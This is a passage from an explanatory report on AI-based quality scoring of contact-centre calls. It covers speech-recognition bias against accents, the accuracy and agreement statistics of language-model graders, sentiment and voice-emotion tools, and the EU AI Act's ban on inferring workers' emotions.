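One old version of Whisper, with an error rate of 33 percent, raises the Indian average, but even the best recogniser made twice as many errors on Indian as on General American speech. If errors fell evenly, a required disclosure of 20 words would be transcribed without error 23 percent of the time at the American average error rate and 5 percent of the time at the Indian one. Real errors cluster and many are harmless, which means far fewer disclosures would be wrongly failed than these figures suggest, but agents with Indian accents would still be wrongly failed more often. Most speakers recorded their calls over the internet in quiet homes, so error rates would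 probably be higher on a busy call floor.

Each group contained only 10 to 16 speakers, and people within a group can differ a lot. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), one commercial service had an error rate of 3.4 percent for one native speaker of Arabic and 7.9 percent for another, so an employer cannot infer how often a service will mishear an agent from the agent's native language.

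The choice of recogniser can matter more than the accent. On English conversations between doctors and patients in India, *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) found error rates of 14 percent for Google's Gemini, 47 percent for Whisper and 75 percent for Google's older speech-to-text service. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than a much smaller version of Whisper, because it added so many words. The larger version turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Recognisers built around a full language model added far fewer words when transcribing the same recordings.

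*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence from real calls in African English, with 16 recordings from call centres in two countries. Services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had error rates of 22 to 30 percent on these recordings. The lowest rate, 13 percent, came from a product of Intron, where the researchers work, and they have not released the recordings. The exact figures mean little because the audio totals less than an hour, but the advantage of training on local speech is plausible. On a separate set of African names, numbers and commands, the large companies' services had error rates of 36 to 52 percent, compared with 12 percent for Intron's.

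Filipino English is poorly covered, although the Philippines is one of the world's main locations for outsourced customer service. In a small test, *Does ChatGPT and Whisper Make Humanoid Robots More Relatable?* (2024) found an average error rate of 3 percent for Filipino speakers, compared with 22 percent for Indian speakers. However, *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a small version of Whisper recognised 98.5 percent of American clips as English but only 74.5 percent of Filipino ones. Picking the wrong language can ruin the whole transcript, but an employer can usually prevent this by specifying the language in the settings.

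People with speech and language disorders also get worse transcripts. Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services in October 2023 and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for a comparison group. Long pauses also raised the error rate. Few agents have aphasia, but some customers do, and an agent who handles such a call patiently may be graded on a bad transcript.

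*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent narrowed reliably with newer releases in only two of eight collections of recordings, and in one of those the latest releases widened it again. For one Ugandan accent, a new model's error rate was 65 points higher than an earlier competing model's. A supplier that changes its recogniser could therefore lower some agents' scores without any change in their work.

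### Models that take in the audio directly

Some newer models can grade the recording directly, including the pauses, interruptions and tone that a transcript mostly loses. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test of automated phone agents, found that a third of failed calls failed only because of events in the audio, such as a reply that took more than three seconds. Software can time such a delay, but subtler judgements depend on the model. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of frustration in patients' calls, two leading models did 4.9 percentage points better with audio than with a transcript, while a freely available model did worse on the real calls. Whether anyone should infer a worker's emotions from their voice is a separate question.

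A model that grades audio without first transcribing it can still mishear words. Gemini takes in audio directly, and its error rate on the African call centre recordings was over 22 percent. These mistakes are also harder to find. An agent can compare a transcript with the recording and point to the missing "not", but can't do this when the model produces only a grade.

### What an employer can do

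The easiest precaution is to record each speaker on a separate channel, which prevents most cases of one speaker's words being attributed to another. The employer should also keep the audio for as long as a worker can dispute the score, and have reviewers listen to it. A reviewer who reads only the transcript lacks the same information as the model did and will confirm the wrong score in good faith.

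Many recognisers can produce a confidence estimate for each word, which an employer can pass on to the grading model and the reviewer. Beck and colleagues used these estimates to check their own human transcripts. They sent back the 10 percent of segments where a recogniser's output differed from the transcript with high enough confidence, and about 40 percent of those contained minor mistakes. An employer could also flag segments where two recognisers disagree. Checking low-confidence words will not catch every invented sentence, however, and some software discards the confidence estimates. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, offers none of Whisper's usual settings for rejecting silence or doubtful text.

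The grading model also needs a third answer besides yes and no, so that it can leave a question ungraded when the relevant passage is unclear. This is fairer than failing the agent, but unclear passages will be more common for agents whose accents the recogniser handles badly. Those agents will either have fewer graded calls or have people listening to their calls more often. Reducing the recogniser's errors is a better remedy. An employer can transcribe a few of each agent's calls by hand, count the recogniser's mistakes in names and required statements, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the recogniser.

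## How a language model grades a conversation, and how accurately

Once the transcript is ready, the software sends it to the grading model with a prompt, the written instructions for the task. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues published the prompts from their tests. The main one tells the model to act as an expert in call centre quality assurance and supplies one rubric question, the transcript and a set of sub-criteria that state what a yes requires. The model must first list evidence from the conversation for each sub-criterion, then combine it into a rationale, and then give its confidence before answering the question.

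The order matters because a language model writes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on what it has already written. If the reply starts with "no", the evidence after it will tend to support a no. Even so, a second prompt from the same researchers, meant to make grading fairer, puts the answer first, followed by one sentence of reasoning and a word-for-word quotation from the transcript. A reviewer can at least check the quotation, and simple software can confirm that the words are in the transcript, although a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

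The model writes its confidence score the same way it writes the rest of its reply, so a stated confidence of 90 does not mean that nine out of ten such verdicts are right. An employer can estimate how many are right by having people regrade a few hundred verdicts with scores around 90 and counting how many they confirm.

Two further prompts produce the coaching notes, one for the agent's strengths and one for weaknesses, each with its own score from 0 to 100. The template for weaknesses has three slots, and the model will probably fill all three even after an excellent call.

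### One invented call, three questions

Suppose a man rings a broadband company because it is still charging his late wife's account. He gives his full name and date of birth before anyone asks. The agent says "I'm sorry for your loss", asks for the postcode, closes the account and refunds two months of charges. He says "okay, thank you" and hangs up four minutes into the call.

The first rubric question is whether the agent checked the caller's identity, and the sub-criterion requires two personal details. The model quotes the lines with the date of birth and the postcode and answers yes, with a confidence of 95. Even for a question this factual, the verdict depends on whether a detail that the caller volunteered counts as a check. If the employer has not specified this, the result will depend on the model's interpretation, which may change from one call to the next.

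The model scores empathy next. It detects the condolence and returns a yes, with a confidence of 75. A person listening to the recording might have heard the agent rush through the phrase while typing, and answered no. Another listener might have thought the agent showed the most empathy by sparing a grieving man a second call, which a search for sympathetic phrases would miss.

The last question is whether the agent showed active listening. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took their questions from rubrics that contact centres use, and the question on active listening has three sub-criteria: the agent acknowledges the customer's concern, confirms having understood it, and explicitly indicates readiness to help. The broadband agent understood the problem at once and fixed it, but didn't repeat it back or say "I can help you with that". The model answers no, with a confidence of 80. That answer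 is a fair reading of the criteria, but most people would find it a silly way to judge the call.

The software then adds up the points. If the three questions carry 50, 20 and 30 points, the result is:

score = points for questions passed / points available = (50 + 20) / 100 = 70 percent

With a pass mark of 80, the call fails because the agent left out a sentence or two. A manager who sees only the score of 70 cannot tell that this is why, and the score does not reflect the stated confidence of 80.

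Some likely mistakes come from how the questions are worded and scored, not from the model's abilities. A yes is usually good for the agent, but one of the published questions is whether the agent avoided assisting the customer, so the software has to count a no as the good answer. Another question is titled "Did Not Match Customer's Tone", but its text is about whether the agent did match it. Someone who set up the scoring from the titles would take points from every agent who matched the customer's tone.

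The fairness prompt also requires the model to answer "no" if the transcript lacks explicit evidence. On most questions a "no" lowers the agent's score, so a garbled or missing line counts against the person who spoke it.

### How often the verdicts match people's

Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the method in *Probing the Depths of Language Model's Contact Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance*. They started from the view that existing models struggled with the subtler parts of contact centre work, such as active listening and the probing questions agents ask to find the underlying problem. They gave eight models a question and a conversation, and had each model list evidence, reason from it and then answer. Larger models showed much more knowledge of contact centre work.

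Ingle and colleagues then tried two ways to make a small model, Phi, perform more like a large one, Sonnet. In the first, Sonnet wrote an evaluation plan for each question, listing what to look for, and Phi followed it. The plan was crucial to Phi's reasoning. In the second, they trained Phi on answers that Sonnet had written. This training is attractive to an employer with millions of calls to grade, but the small model will also learn some of the large one's mistakes.

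Mayilvaghanan and colleagues later measured accuracy on a larger scale, as part of their study of fairness. They used 30 questions about real calls, which lasted 20 minutes on average. They classed 20 of the questions as subjective and 10 as objective. Three trained annotators answered each question independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. The 18 models matched that answer 82.2 percent of the time on average, with a range of 65.9 to 93.8 percent.

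Model size still affected the scores. Amazon's three smaller Nova models scored between 77 and 80 percent, while the largest, Nova Premier, had the top score of 93.8. Claude 4 Sonnet was close behind at 93.2. Current models would probably do better than these older ones. But employers pay for each call they grade, so those that grade every call have a reason to choose a small model or keep an old one.

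Even at 94 percent accuracy, the best of these figures, a model gets three questions wrong per call on a rubric of 50 questions, about as long as the one at Co-op Legal Services. At the average of 82 percent, it gets nine wrong. Some of the errors will favour the agent and some will not, so the total score may be roughly right despite them. But a wrong criticism and an undeserved compliment in the coaching notes do not cancel out.

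Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested newer models on a purely factual task. They planted a false fact in a set of source passages, had models write answers from the altered passages, and then had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash check the answers against the originals. This resembles checking an agent's statements against company policy, though without the crosstalk and mishearing of a real call. The models caught the false fact 85 percent of the time when an answer just repeated it, but 67 percent of the time when the answer also included the true version. They might similarly miss an agent's error if the agent quotes both the wrong fee and the right one in the same call.

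The results on false alarms were better. Human reviewers checked 25 cases in which a model seemed to have objected to a sound answer, and none was a genuine false alarm. In some cases the model had found a different, real error; in others the answer key was wrong; and a few were unclear. Anyone testing a grading model should therefore check disagreements before counting them all as the model's mistakes.

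The three models also performed similarly on this task. They were no more likely to miss planted errors in text they had written than in other text, which is relevant where agents read out replies that a model has suggested.

Judgements about how well a conversation went are much less uniform. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained human graders on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The agents on these calls were software, so the results may not apply exactly to human staff. The models and people gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but the models' scores for user experience were about twice as high. The largest gap was on safety in irreversible actions. In one set of telecom calls, a human grader gave an average of 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 gave about 0.18.

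Singh and colleagues compared average scores over whole sets of conversations, so even the close results need some caution. Two graders can have the same average but fail different calls. This may not matter to a company tracking its overall service quality, but the averages don't show an agent whose call failed whether that call was graded correctly.

### What 90 percent agreement means

The consulting firm McKinsey is more optimistic. Its *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated quality assurance could be more than 90 percent accurate, compared with 70 to 80 percent for manual scoring, and could cut the cost by more than half. It says one financial services company got above 90 percent "across key quality parameters". The estimate is based on the firm's "early work in this space". McKinsey doesn't give a sample size, list the questions, or explain who decided which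 verdicts were right.

The number may well be true, since the best models in the Observe.AI test were also above 90 percent, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many calls passed. Most calls in a competent contact centre are acceptable, so two graders who pass nearly every call will agree on nearly every call, even if neither grades carefully.

Kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two graders achieve:

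kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a model grade the same 100 calls, each passes 90, and they give the same grade to 90 of them. If each had chosen which calls to pass at random, they would on average both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the calls and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

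In this result, the person and the model each failed ten calls, but only five of those calls were the same. The person therefore passed half of the calls that the model failed, even though the two agreed on 90 percent of all calls.

A useless model can have even higher raw agreement. If a person passes 95 percent of calls, a program that passes every call without reading it will agree with that person 95 percent of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

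By contrast, a lower percentage of agreement can reflect much better grading. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, a model rated customers' sentiment on a scale of 1 to 5. On 500 conversations it matched human labels 87.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. These figures imply that the two would have agreed by chance only about 30 percent of the time, because the ratings were spread over several values.

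The test by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues was also harder to pass by luck, because half of the correct answers were yes and half were no. Chance agreement on such a test is 50 percent, however often the model answers yes. The table lists the examples.

| Comparison | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model each pass 90% of calls | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Model passes everything, person passes 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
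| Alibaba customers' sentiment | 87.4% | 30% | 0.82 |
| Average of 18 models, balanced questions | 82.2% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Best of 18 models, balanced questions | 93.8% | 50% | 0.88 |

A balanced test has its own drawback, because passes and fails are not evenly split in real contact centres. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts should be passes, and each model is equally accurate on good and bad work, the best model would correctly fail 94 of the 100 bad cases and wrongly fail about 56 of the good ones. More than a third of its fails would be wrong. The average model would correctly fail 82 and wrongly fail about 160, so about two-thirds of its fails would be wrong even though 82 percent of its verdicts were right.

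Kappa also falls when failures become rare, to about 0.72 for the best model and 0.39 for the average one. A supplier's kappa from a balanced test therefore does not apply to the employer's own calls. An employer should also ask how many of the model's fail verdicts a careful person would agree with.

### How far human graders agree with each other

All of these figures treat the human verdict as correct. Human graders disagree too, and on some questions they disagree a lot.

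The three graders in the study by Singh and colleagues had training and a shared rubric. They spent around 24 to 36 minutes on each case, reading the conversation beside a version of how it should have gone. Their average scores for user experience in the telecom calls were never more than 0.04 apart. But in one set of retail calls, their scores for whether the agent reached the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors were 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26. They disagreed even on how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, with averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 in one set of telecom calls.

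*Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (2026) reports a similar spread in a test of an AI system for local government. Agreement between the human graders, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for fluency and about 0.65 for conciseness and safety. This is respectable agreement for questions of judgement, but graders could still often disagree in good faith about a single conversation.

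Ordinary QA staff, such as Nashville's reviewers, probably agree with each other less than graders in a study do, because they have less time for each call. Their disagreement is the best argument for automated scoring. If two supervisors would grade the same call differently, an agent's result already depends on who reviewed it, and using a model as good as one of them is no worse.

Low human accuracy also limits what vendors can show with their favourite comparison, a model's agreement with human graders. Suppose manual graders are right 75 percent of the time, the middle of McKinsey's range, and a model agrees with them on 90 percent of yes or no verdicts. The model is then right between 65 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how often it is right in the 10 percent of cases where they differ. To show that a model is more than 90 percent accurate when ordinary graders are right 75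 percent of the time, a company needs to compare it with something more accurate than those graders.

The usual way to reduce the effect of individual graders' mistakes is to use a panel. If three graders are each right 75 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 84 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues also sent the most disputed conversations to a fourth, senior grader. Panels are expensive, and a majority verdict doesn't show how close the vote was. A model that agrees with the one dissenting grader on "Was the agent empathetic?" gets a zero for that question, even though the question may have no single right answer.

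An employer could instead have two people independently grade a sample of calls and compare the model with each of them. If the model agrees with either person about as often as they agree with each other, it is doing as well as the employer can expect. If the two people rarely agree on a question, the employer should rewrite it or take it out of the score, because no model can grade it reliably.

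### Changes in the prompt, the model or nothing at all

Some models give different answers to the same question about the same transcript. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly, and verdicts changed 3.8 percent of the time on average. On a 50-question rubric, that is about two verdicts per call. The rate was 9 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku was consistent but right only 79 percent of the time, so it made the same mistakes on every run.

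The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Phi graded better with the evaluation plans, which were just more detailed instructions about what to look for, so careful sub-criteria should help an employer too. But a manager can also raise or lower a whole team's scores by editing a sentence, perhaps without noticing. For example, changing "acknowledges the customer's feelings" to "acknowledges the customer's feelings throughout the call" would probably turn the broadband agent's yes into a no.

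Researchers have also found that length, style and the order of answers can sway models that judge written text, according to Selvam and Ghosh's review of earlier work. Much of this evidence comes from tasks in which a model picks the better of several answers, which is more subjective than answering a yes or no question with sub-criteria. The evidence is still a reason to check whether long calls get systematically different scores. The calls in the Observe.AI test ran from 6 minutes to an hour, and a longer call gives the model more places to find a fault or an apology.

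Rating scales can also make a really bad conversation look mediocre. The grading model in the local government test never used the lowest rating and tended to give scores in the middle. Yes-or-no questions remove the middle option, but they force a verdict on borderline cases.

A new model version can change scores more than any edit to the prompt. Singh and colleagues used language models to score how well the agent avoided unnecessary confirmations in one set of retail calls. GPT-4.1 gave about twice the human score and GPT-5 gave about half of it, nearly a fourfold difference between two models from the same company. An employer that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have seen its agents' scores on this measure drop sharply, even if the agents were working exactly as before.

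An employer can keep a few hundred calls that people have graded carefully, rescore them after any change to the prompt or the model, and check the results for each question separately. It should also avoid comparing an agent's scores from before the change with those from after it. Suppliers can make these precautions difficult by updating their models without telling customers, so the contract should require notice of changes.

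### Solved problems and satisfied customers

Even if a model agrees with human graders on every call, its scores may not be valid, meaning that they may not measure what the employer cares about.

One of the published rubric questions, which Mayilvaghanan and colleagues class as objective, shows how the gap arises. The question is whether the agent resolved the customer's issue. The answer is yes if the agent provides a resolution or a full clarification by the end of the call and the customer acknowledges it, even with just "okay" or "thanks". But people also say "okay" when they have given up. A refund the agent promised may never arrive, and the customer may call back angry and get a different agent.

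Another question is whether the customer had a positive experience. The sub-criteria count a neutral experience as positive, so the answer is yes unless the customer shows clear dissatisfaction, "regardless of whether the issue was resolved". This standard is lenient on agents, who often have to deliver bad news about policies they did not make, but it measures satisfaction poorly because many dissatisfied customers stay polite and then cancel.

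Models may also judge too readily that a problem has been solved. In one set of telecom calls, Singh and colleagues' human graders gave scores between 0.06 and 0.11 for reaching the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors, while the two models gave about 0.32 and 0.35. Experience of the business helps with such judgements. In the Alibaba study, a customer opened with "Hello" and asked why a promotional credit did not work. The model relied on the greeting and rated the mood as neutral, but the human annotators knew that people who ask this are usually a little annoyed.

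Some of the information needed to grade a conversation is not in the transcript. McKinsey concedes that a model has limited ability to verify "unseen data" that agents use, such as an account page or an internal policy, and advises companies to identify which questions can be answered from the transcript and which need other records. This is sound advice, and an employer who follows it may find that the most important questions need other records.

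McKinsey also expects automated QA to raise customer satisfaction by 5 to 10 percent. Such a rise would not show that the scores were valid, since agents might improve because of better training or because they knew that every call was being scored. A direct test would compare the scores with what happened afterwards, such as whether customers whose calls scored 95 rang back about the same problem less often, or gave better survey ratings, than customers whose calls scored 70. The calls compared have to be of the same kind, because an agent who handles cancellations will have unhappier customers than one who books upgrades. Survey ratings can also mislead, because most customers ignore surveys and those who reply may be unusually pleased or cross.

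Most contact centres already hold the records needed for such a test. The test is harder to run in work like that of Co-op Legal Services, where an adviser can make a serious mistake about a will, the client can still be delighted with the call, and nobody may discover the mistake until the client has died.

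## Sentiment and emotion scores

Many products also report how the people on a call felt or came across. Vendors use words such as "sentiment", "tone" and "empathy" for three different measures: whether the words are positive or negative, which emotion the voice suggests, and whether a language model judges the agent empathetic or friendly. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, warns that a tool sold as sentiment analysis may infer anger or stress from the voice. An employer needs to find out which measures it has bought, because each goes wrong in different ways and the EU bans inferring employees' emotions from their voices.

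### How software produces the scores

Sentiment analysis labels the words in a transcript, chat or email as positive, negative or neutral. The simplest tools look each word up in a list, where "thanks" might have a positive value and "useless" a negative one. Others learn from sentences that people have labelled, and a language model can label text with only an instruction. The software can label each turn, meaning everything one person says before the other speaks, and average the labels to get a score for the call. This analysis doesn't use tone of voice. Cogito, a company that sells voice analysis, points out that a customer who says "That's great" may be sincere or sarcastic.

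Voice emotion recognition software analyses the recording of a call. It measures features such as pitch, volume and speed, or uses a neural network to turn the sound into numbers. A classifier trained on clips that people have labelled then picks an emotion for each short stretch of speech. For MSP-Podcast, a large collection of natural speech, at least five online raters labelled each clip, according to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). Raters chose a main emotion from nine options, including neutral and "other", and could add others such as "frustrated" or "annoyed". The labels therefore record how a speaker sounded to strangers, which may differ from what the speaker felt. A product can turn the results into a call score, for instance by calculating the share of clips in which the agent sounded angry.

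A language model judges empathy like any other item on the rubric. It answers from the transcript, and the employer decides how many points the answer is worth. The answer describes what the employee said and doesn't have to include a claim about their feelings, but a stock phrase can be enough to earn a yes.

### A grieving customer and a low score

In the call from the widower whose broadband company was still charging his late wife's account, suppose that he and the agent each speak six times. A sentiment tool labels his first three turns, about the death and the charges, as negative, the next two as neutral, and "okay, thank you" as positive. It labels the agent's news of the refund as positive and four other turns as neutral. If the tool uses a word list, it may label the agent's remaining turn, "I'm sorry for your loss", as negative because of "sorry" and "loss".

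Now suppose that another agent sells an upgrade to a cheerful customer and forgets to mention the fee. All six of the customer's turns are positive, as are four of the agent's, and the agent's other two are neutral. A simple score for either call is:

sentiment = (positive turns − negative turns) / all turns counted

| Turns counted | Widower's call | Upgrade call |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | −0.17 | +0.83 |
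| The customer's | −0.33 | +1.00 |
| The agent's | 0 | +0.67 |
| Change in the customer's score from the first half to the second | +1.33 | 0 |

The agent who did everything right has the lower score on three of the four measures. This attribution problem arises because the software can detect that the customer is unhappy, but not whether the agent, the company or a death is the reason. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) describes the same problem with tools that read staff's messages to each other. They can detect a drop in a team's mood, but not whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it.

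Measuring the change in a customer's sentiment over the call gives due credit to an agent who calms an angry customer. However, an agent whose customer is happy from the start has no room to improve the score, and one who has to refuse a refund at the end of a friendly call will seem to have handled it badly. Some angry callers also calm down once they have voiced their complaint, whatever the agent does.

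Counting only the agent's turns keeps the customer's mood out of the score, provided that the software attributes each line to the right speaker, but it also removes most of the evidence that the agent helped. A word list could score an agent who answers a grieving man with "wonderful" and "absolutely" higher than one who offers condolences. A language model would probably rate the condolences as kind, which is a good reason to prefer it to a word list.

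An employer can also compare each call only with others on the same subject, such as bereavement. This requires enough calls on each subject and a reliable way to sort them.

Scoring every call reduces the effect of luck on an agent's average score. If call scores typically vary by 0.5 around their average, and agents receive calls at random, luck will move an agent's average by about 0.1 over 25 calls but by less than 0.02 over 800. But many centres send their hardest callers to their most skilled staff, and those agents will have lower sentiment scores no matter how many calls are scored.

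### What a voice gives away

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably infer an emotion from its outward signs. Some think emotions have typical expressions, which software can learn from enough examples. Critics reply that people express the same emotion in many ways and that one expression can have many causes. Much of the dispute concerns faces. An expert cited in Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* says Americans scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, and people also scowl when they concentrate. Voices may be more informative than faces, but call centre staff have to sound pleasant whatever their mood, so their voices may mostly show how well they do that part of the job.

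If an employer only cares how the agent sounds to customers, labels from strangers are the right ones, but software often can't predict them. Most of the widely used collections of emotional speech feature actors performing scripted emotions, and Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025) note in *ABHINAYA* that models trained on them do poorly in real conditions. Their own system came fourth of 166 entries in a 2025 contest that used MSP-Podcast instead. After they finished training one of its parts, it had the best published result.

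The contest measured F1, which combines the share of a model's "angry" labels that are right with the share of angry clips that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The final figure is the average over eight emotions with equal numbers of clips, so random guessing would score about 12.5 percent. The organisers' system scored 32.9 percent, and Dutta and colleagues' improved system scored 44.0 percent. The table shows their results for each emotion on a separate set of clips that they used during development.

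| Emotion | Best voice-only model | Language model reading the transcript | Five models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 63% | 40% | 63% |
| Sad | 51% | 41% | 56% |
| Angry | 51% | 32% | 51% |
| Surprise | 37% | 33% | 43% |
| Neutral | 37% | 31% | 40% |
| Disgust | 32% | 33% | 36% |
| Fear | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| Contempt | 14% | 22% | 23% |

Voice is clearly useful for recognizing happiness, sadness and anger. But the language model, which received no audio and had no training for this task, averaged 33 percent, compared with 38 percent for the best voice-only model. The language model did better than the voice-only model on fear and contempt.

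As with rubric questions, a balanced test is easier than real work, where most speech is neutral. In the podcast training data, neutral clips outnumbered fearful ones by almost 26 to one. Suppose an agent sounds angry in 10 of 1,000 clips. Suppose also that a detector finds half the angry clips and is right half the time on a balanced test, which is roughly the level in the table. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other emotions, it will catch five of the ten and wrongly label about 70 other clips as angry. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. A product could raise its threshold to avoid this, but it would then miss more real anger.

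The contest also left out clips on which the raters could not agree. A call-centre product has to score that kind of speech too, and over a phone line, though it can use a whole conversation rather than one short clip. Vendors' own accuracy figures need particular care, because results in this field have often been hard to reproduce. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites an earlier finding that 81 percent of papers using one popular collection had irreproducible results, mainly because there was no standard way to split the clips between training and testing.

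General-purpose models that take in audio may eventually do better. *EmoS* (2026) tested several on a broader set of questions about perceiving, understanding and responding to emotions in speech. People averaged 84.8 percent, GPT-4o-Audio 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6, while guessing would give about 26. Both models are now old, and current ones may have closed some of the gap. The human score suggests that speech carries emotional information listeners can use, which counts against the strongest sceptics' view.

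Errors probably affect some workers more than others. Fisher lists accent, dialect, disability, neurodiversity, cultural norms, background noise and a bad line among the things that affect how a person sounds. If the raters who label training clips mistake flat intonation for boredom, the classifier will learn the same mistake, and an autistic agent who speaks that way could get low scores all year. This example describes a plausible mechanism, not a measured error rate for any call centre product. An employer can test for the problem by having people who know the agents check a sample of the labels.

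*Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (Andalibi, 2024) reports on a survey of 395 American adults, 36 percent of whom raised the possibility that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value. The survey deliberately over-represented people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness, so the figure does not describe the whole workforce.

### MetLife's voice coaching

The American insurer MetLife has used Cogito's software in its call centres for years. Cogito grew out of research at MIT and tracks the voices of both customer and agent during the call, according to MIT News. The company claims to analyse more than 200 voice signals. According to a press report reproduced by Best Practice AI, if the software detects an irritated customer, or an agent who sounds bored, tired or rushed, it displays a notice on the agent's screen that suggests slowing down, speaking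 up or sounding more sympathetic, with a coffee cup shown to agents who sound tired.

MetLife's managers said that the program, by then in ten American call centres, had raised customer satisfaction by 13 percent and the rate at which agents solved problems in a single call by 3.5 percent. Cogito's *AI Makes Your Call Centers Brand Differentiators* gives 5 percent for the second figure and adds that calls became up to 10 percent shorter. The buyer and the seller both have reasons to favour the product. The gains may well be real, but they don't show that the software can read emotions. Some of its prompts concern speed and long pauses, which a computer can measure well, and those prompts alone might account for the improvement. MetLife could test this by giving some agents only those prompts and others the emotional ones too.

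Some of the staff liked Cogito. One employee said it had helped her cut her average call time nearly in half, and another said it helped her speak more slowly, according to Best Practice AI. A case manager said management had constantly presented it as a tool to help staff improve. According to the same account, the software also gives managers far more insight into their employees' work. Humana, another insurer, did not require its agents to use Cogito but considered including its assessments in their bonuses, according to 311 Institute's *In bizarre twist AI gets a job coaching call center staff*. Agents can ignore a coffee cup icon that appears by mistake, but a mistaken assessment could affect their pay if it counted toward their bonuses.

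### Burger King's headset

Burger King's system began with the much simpler ability to track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was testing headsets in 500 American restaurants, with an assistant called Patty that runs on OpenAI's technology. Patty also answers questions about recipes and warns managers when supplies run low.

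The company told Durbin that the purpose was coaching and that it was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* quotes an interview in which the company's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, described keywords as one way to work out how to define friendliness. The BBC's *Burger King rolls out AI headsets that track employee 'friendliness'* reports that a promotional video for the system showed "friendliness scores" for whole restaurants.

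Software can usually count keywords such as "thank you" accurately in a quiet room, but the count is a crude measure of friendliness. An employee can mutter every keyword without looking up, or be charming without using any of them. Scoring the restaurant instead of the person offers some protection, but little if one employee handles the drive-through for a whole shift, because a manager can use the rota to work out whose score it is.

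QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, reports that some fast-food systems produce scores and rankings for individual employees that can influence scheduling and discipline. It lists Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King among the companies using or testing monitoring technology, but does not specify which of them rank individuals.

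Burger King may also track more than keywords. Roux said the company was "iterating" on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*. No US federal law specifically prevents an employer from capturing tone of voice, but it would probably be illegal in the EU.

### The EU's ban on reading workers' emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers vendors as well as employers, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025). The main reasons in the Act's preamble are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and workers' weak position to resist them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds similar reasoning in Hungary's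 earlier decision against Budapest Bank.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. It may track anger or impatience in its customers' voices, for instance to help staff cope with those customers. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also lists tracking call centre employees' emotions as a banned practice in *Prohibited practices*.

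An employer cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, because the Commission interprets "emotions" broadly enough to cover a system that detects an "angry attitude" in the voice. Noting that someone has raised their voice or is whispering is not emotion recognition unless the software infers feelings from it. A dashboard could therefore show that an agent spoke loudly and interrupted four times, but not that the agent was irritated. Physical states such as fatigue also fall outside the ban. MetLife's coffee cup might therefore be lawful in Europe if it responds only to tiredness, but a warning that an agent sounds bored would be much harder to defend.

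The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach HR and cannot affect the worker's assessment or promotion. Live coaching like MetLife's might qualify if only the agent saw the prompts, but it would not if managers could use them in a review.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may not monitor stress in general or look for burnout, even with kind intentions. An employer could measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machinery, but could not reuse the data to judge performance. Voice monitors that analyse emergency calls are outside the ban, although they inevitably also capture the call-taker's voice. The emergency service must make sure that this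 does not harm its staff.

### Why text falls outside the ban

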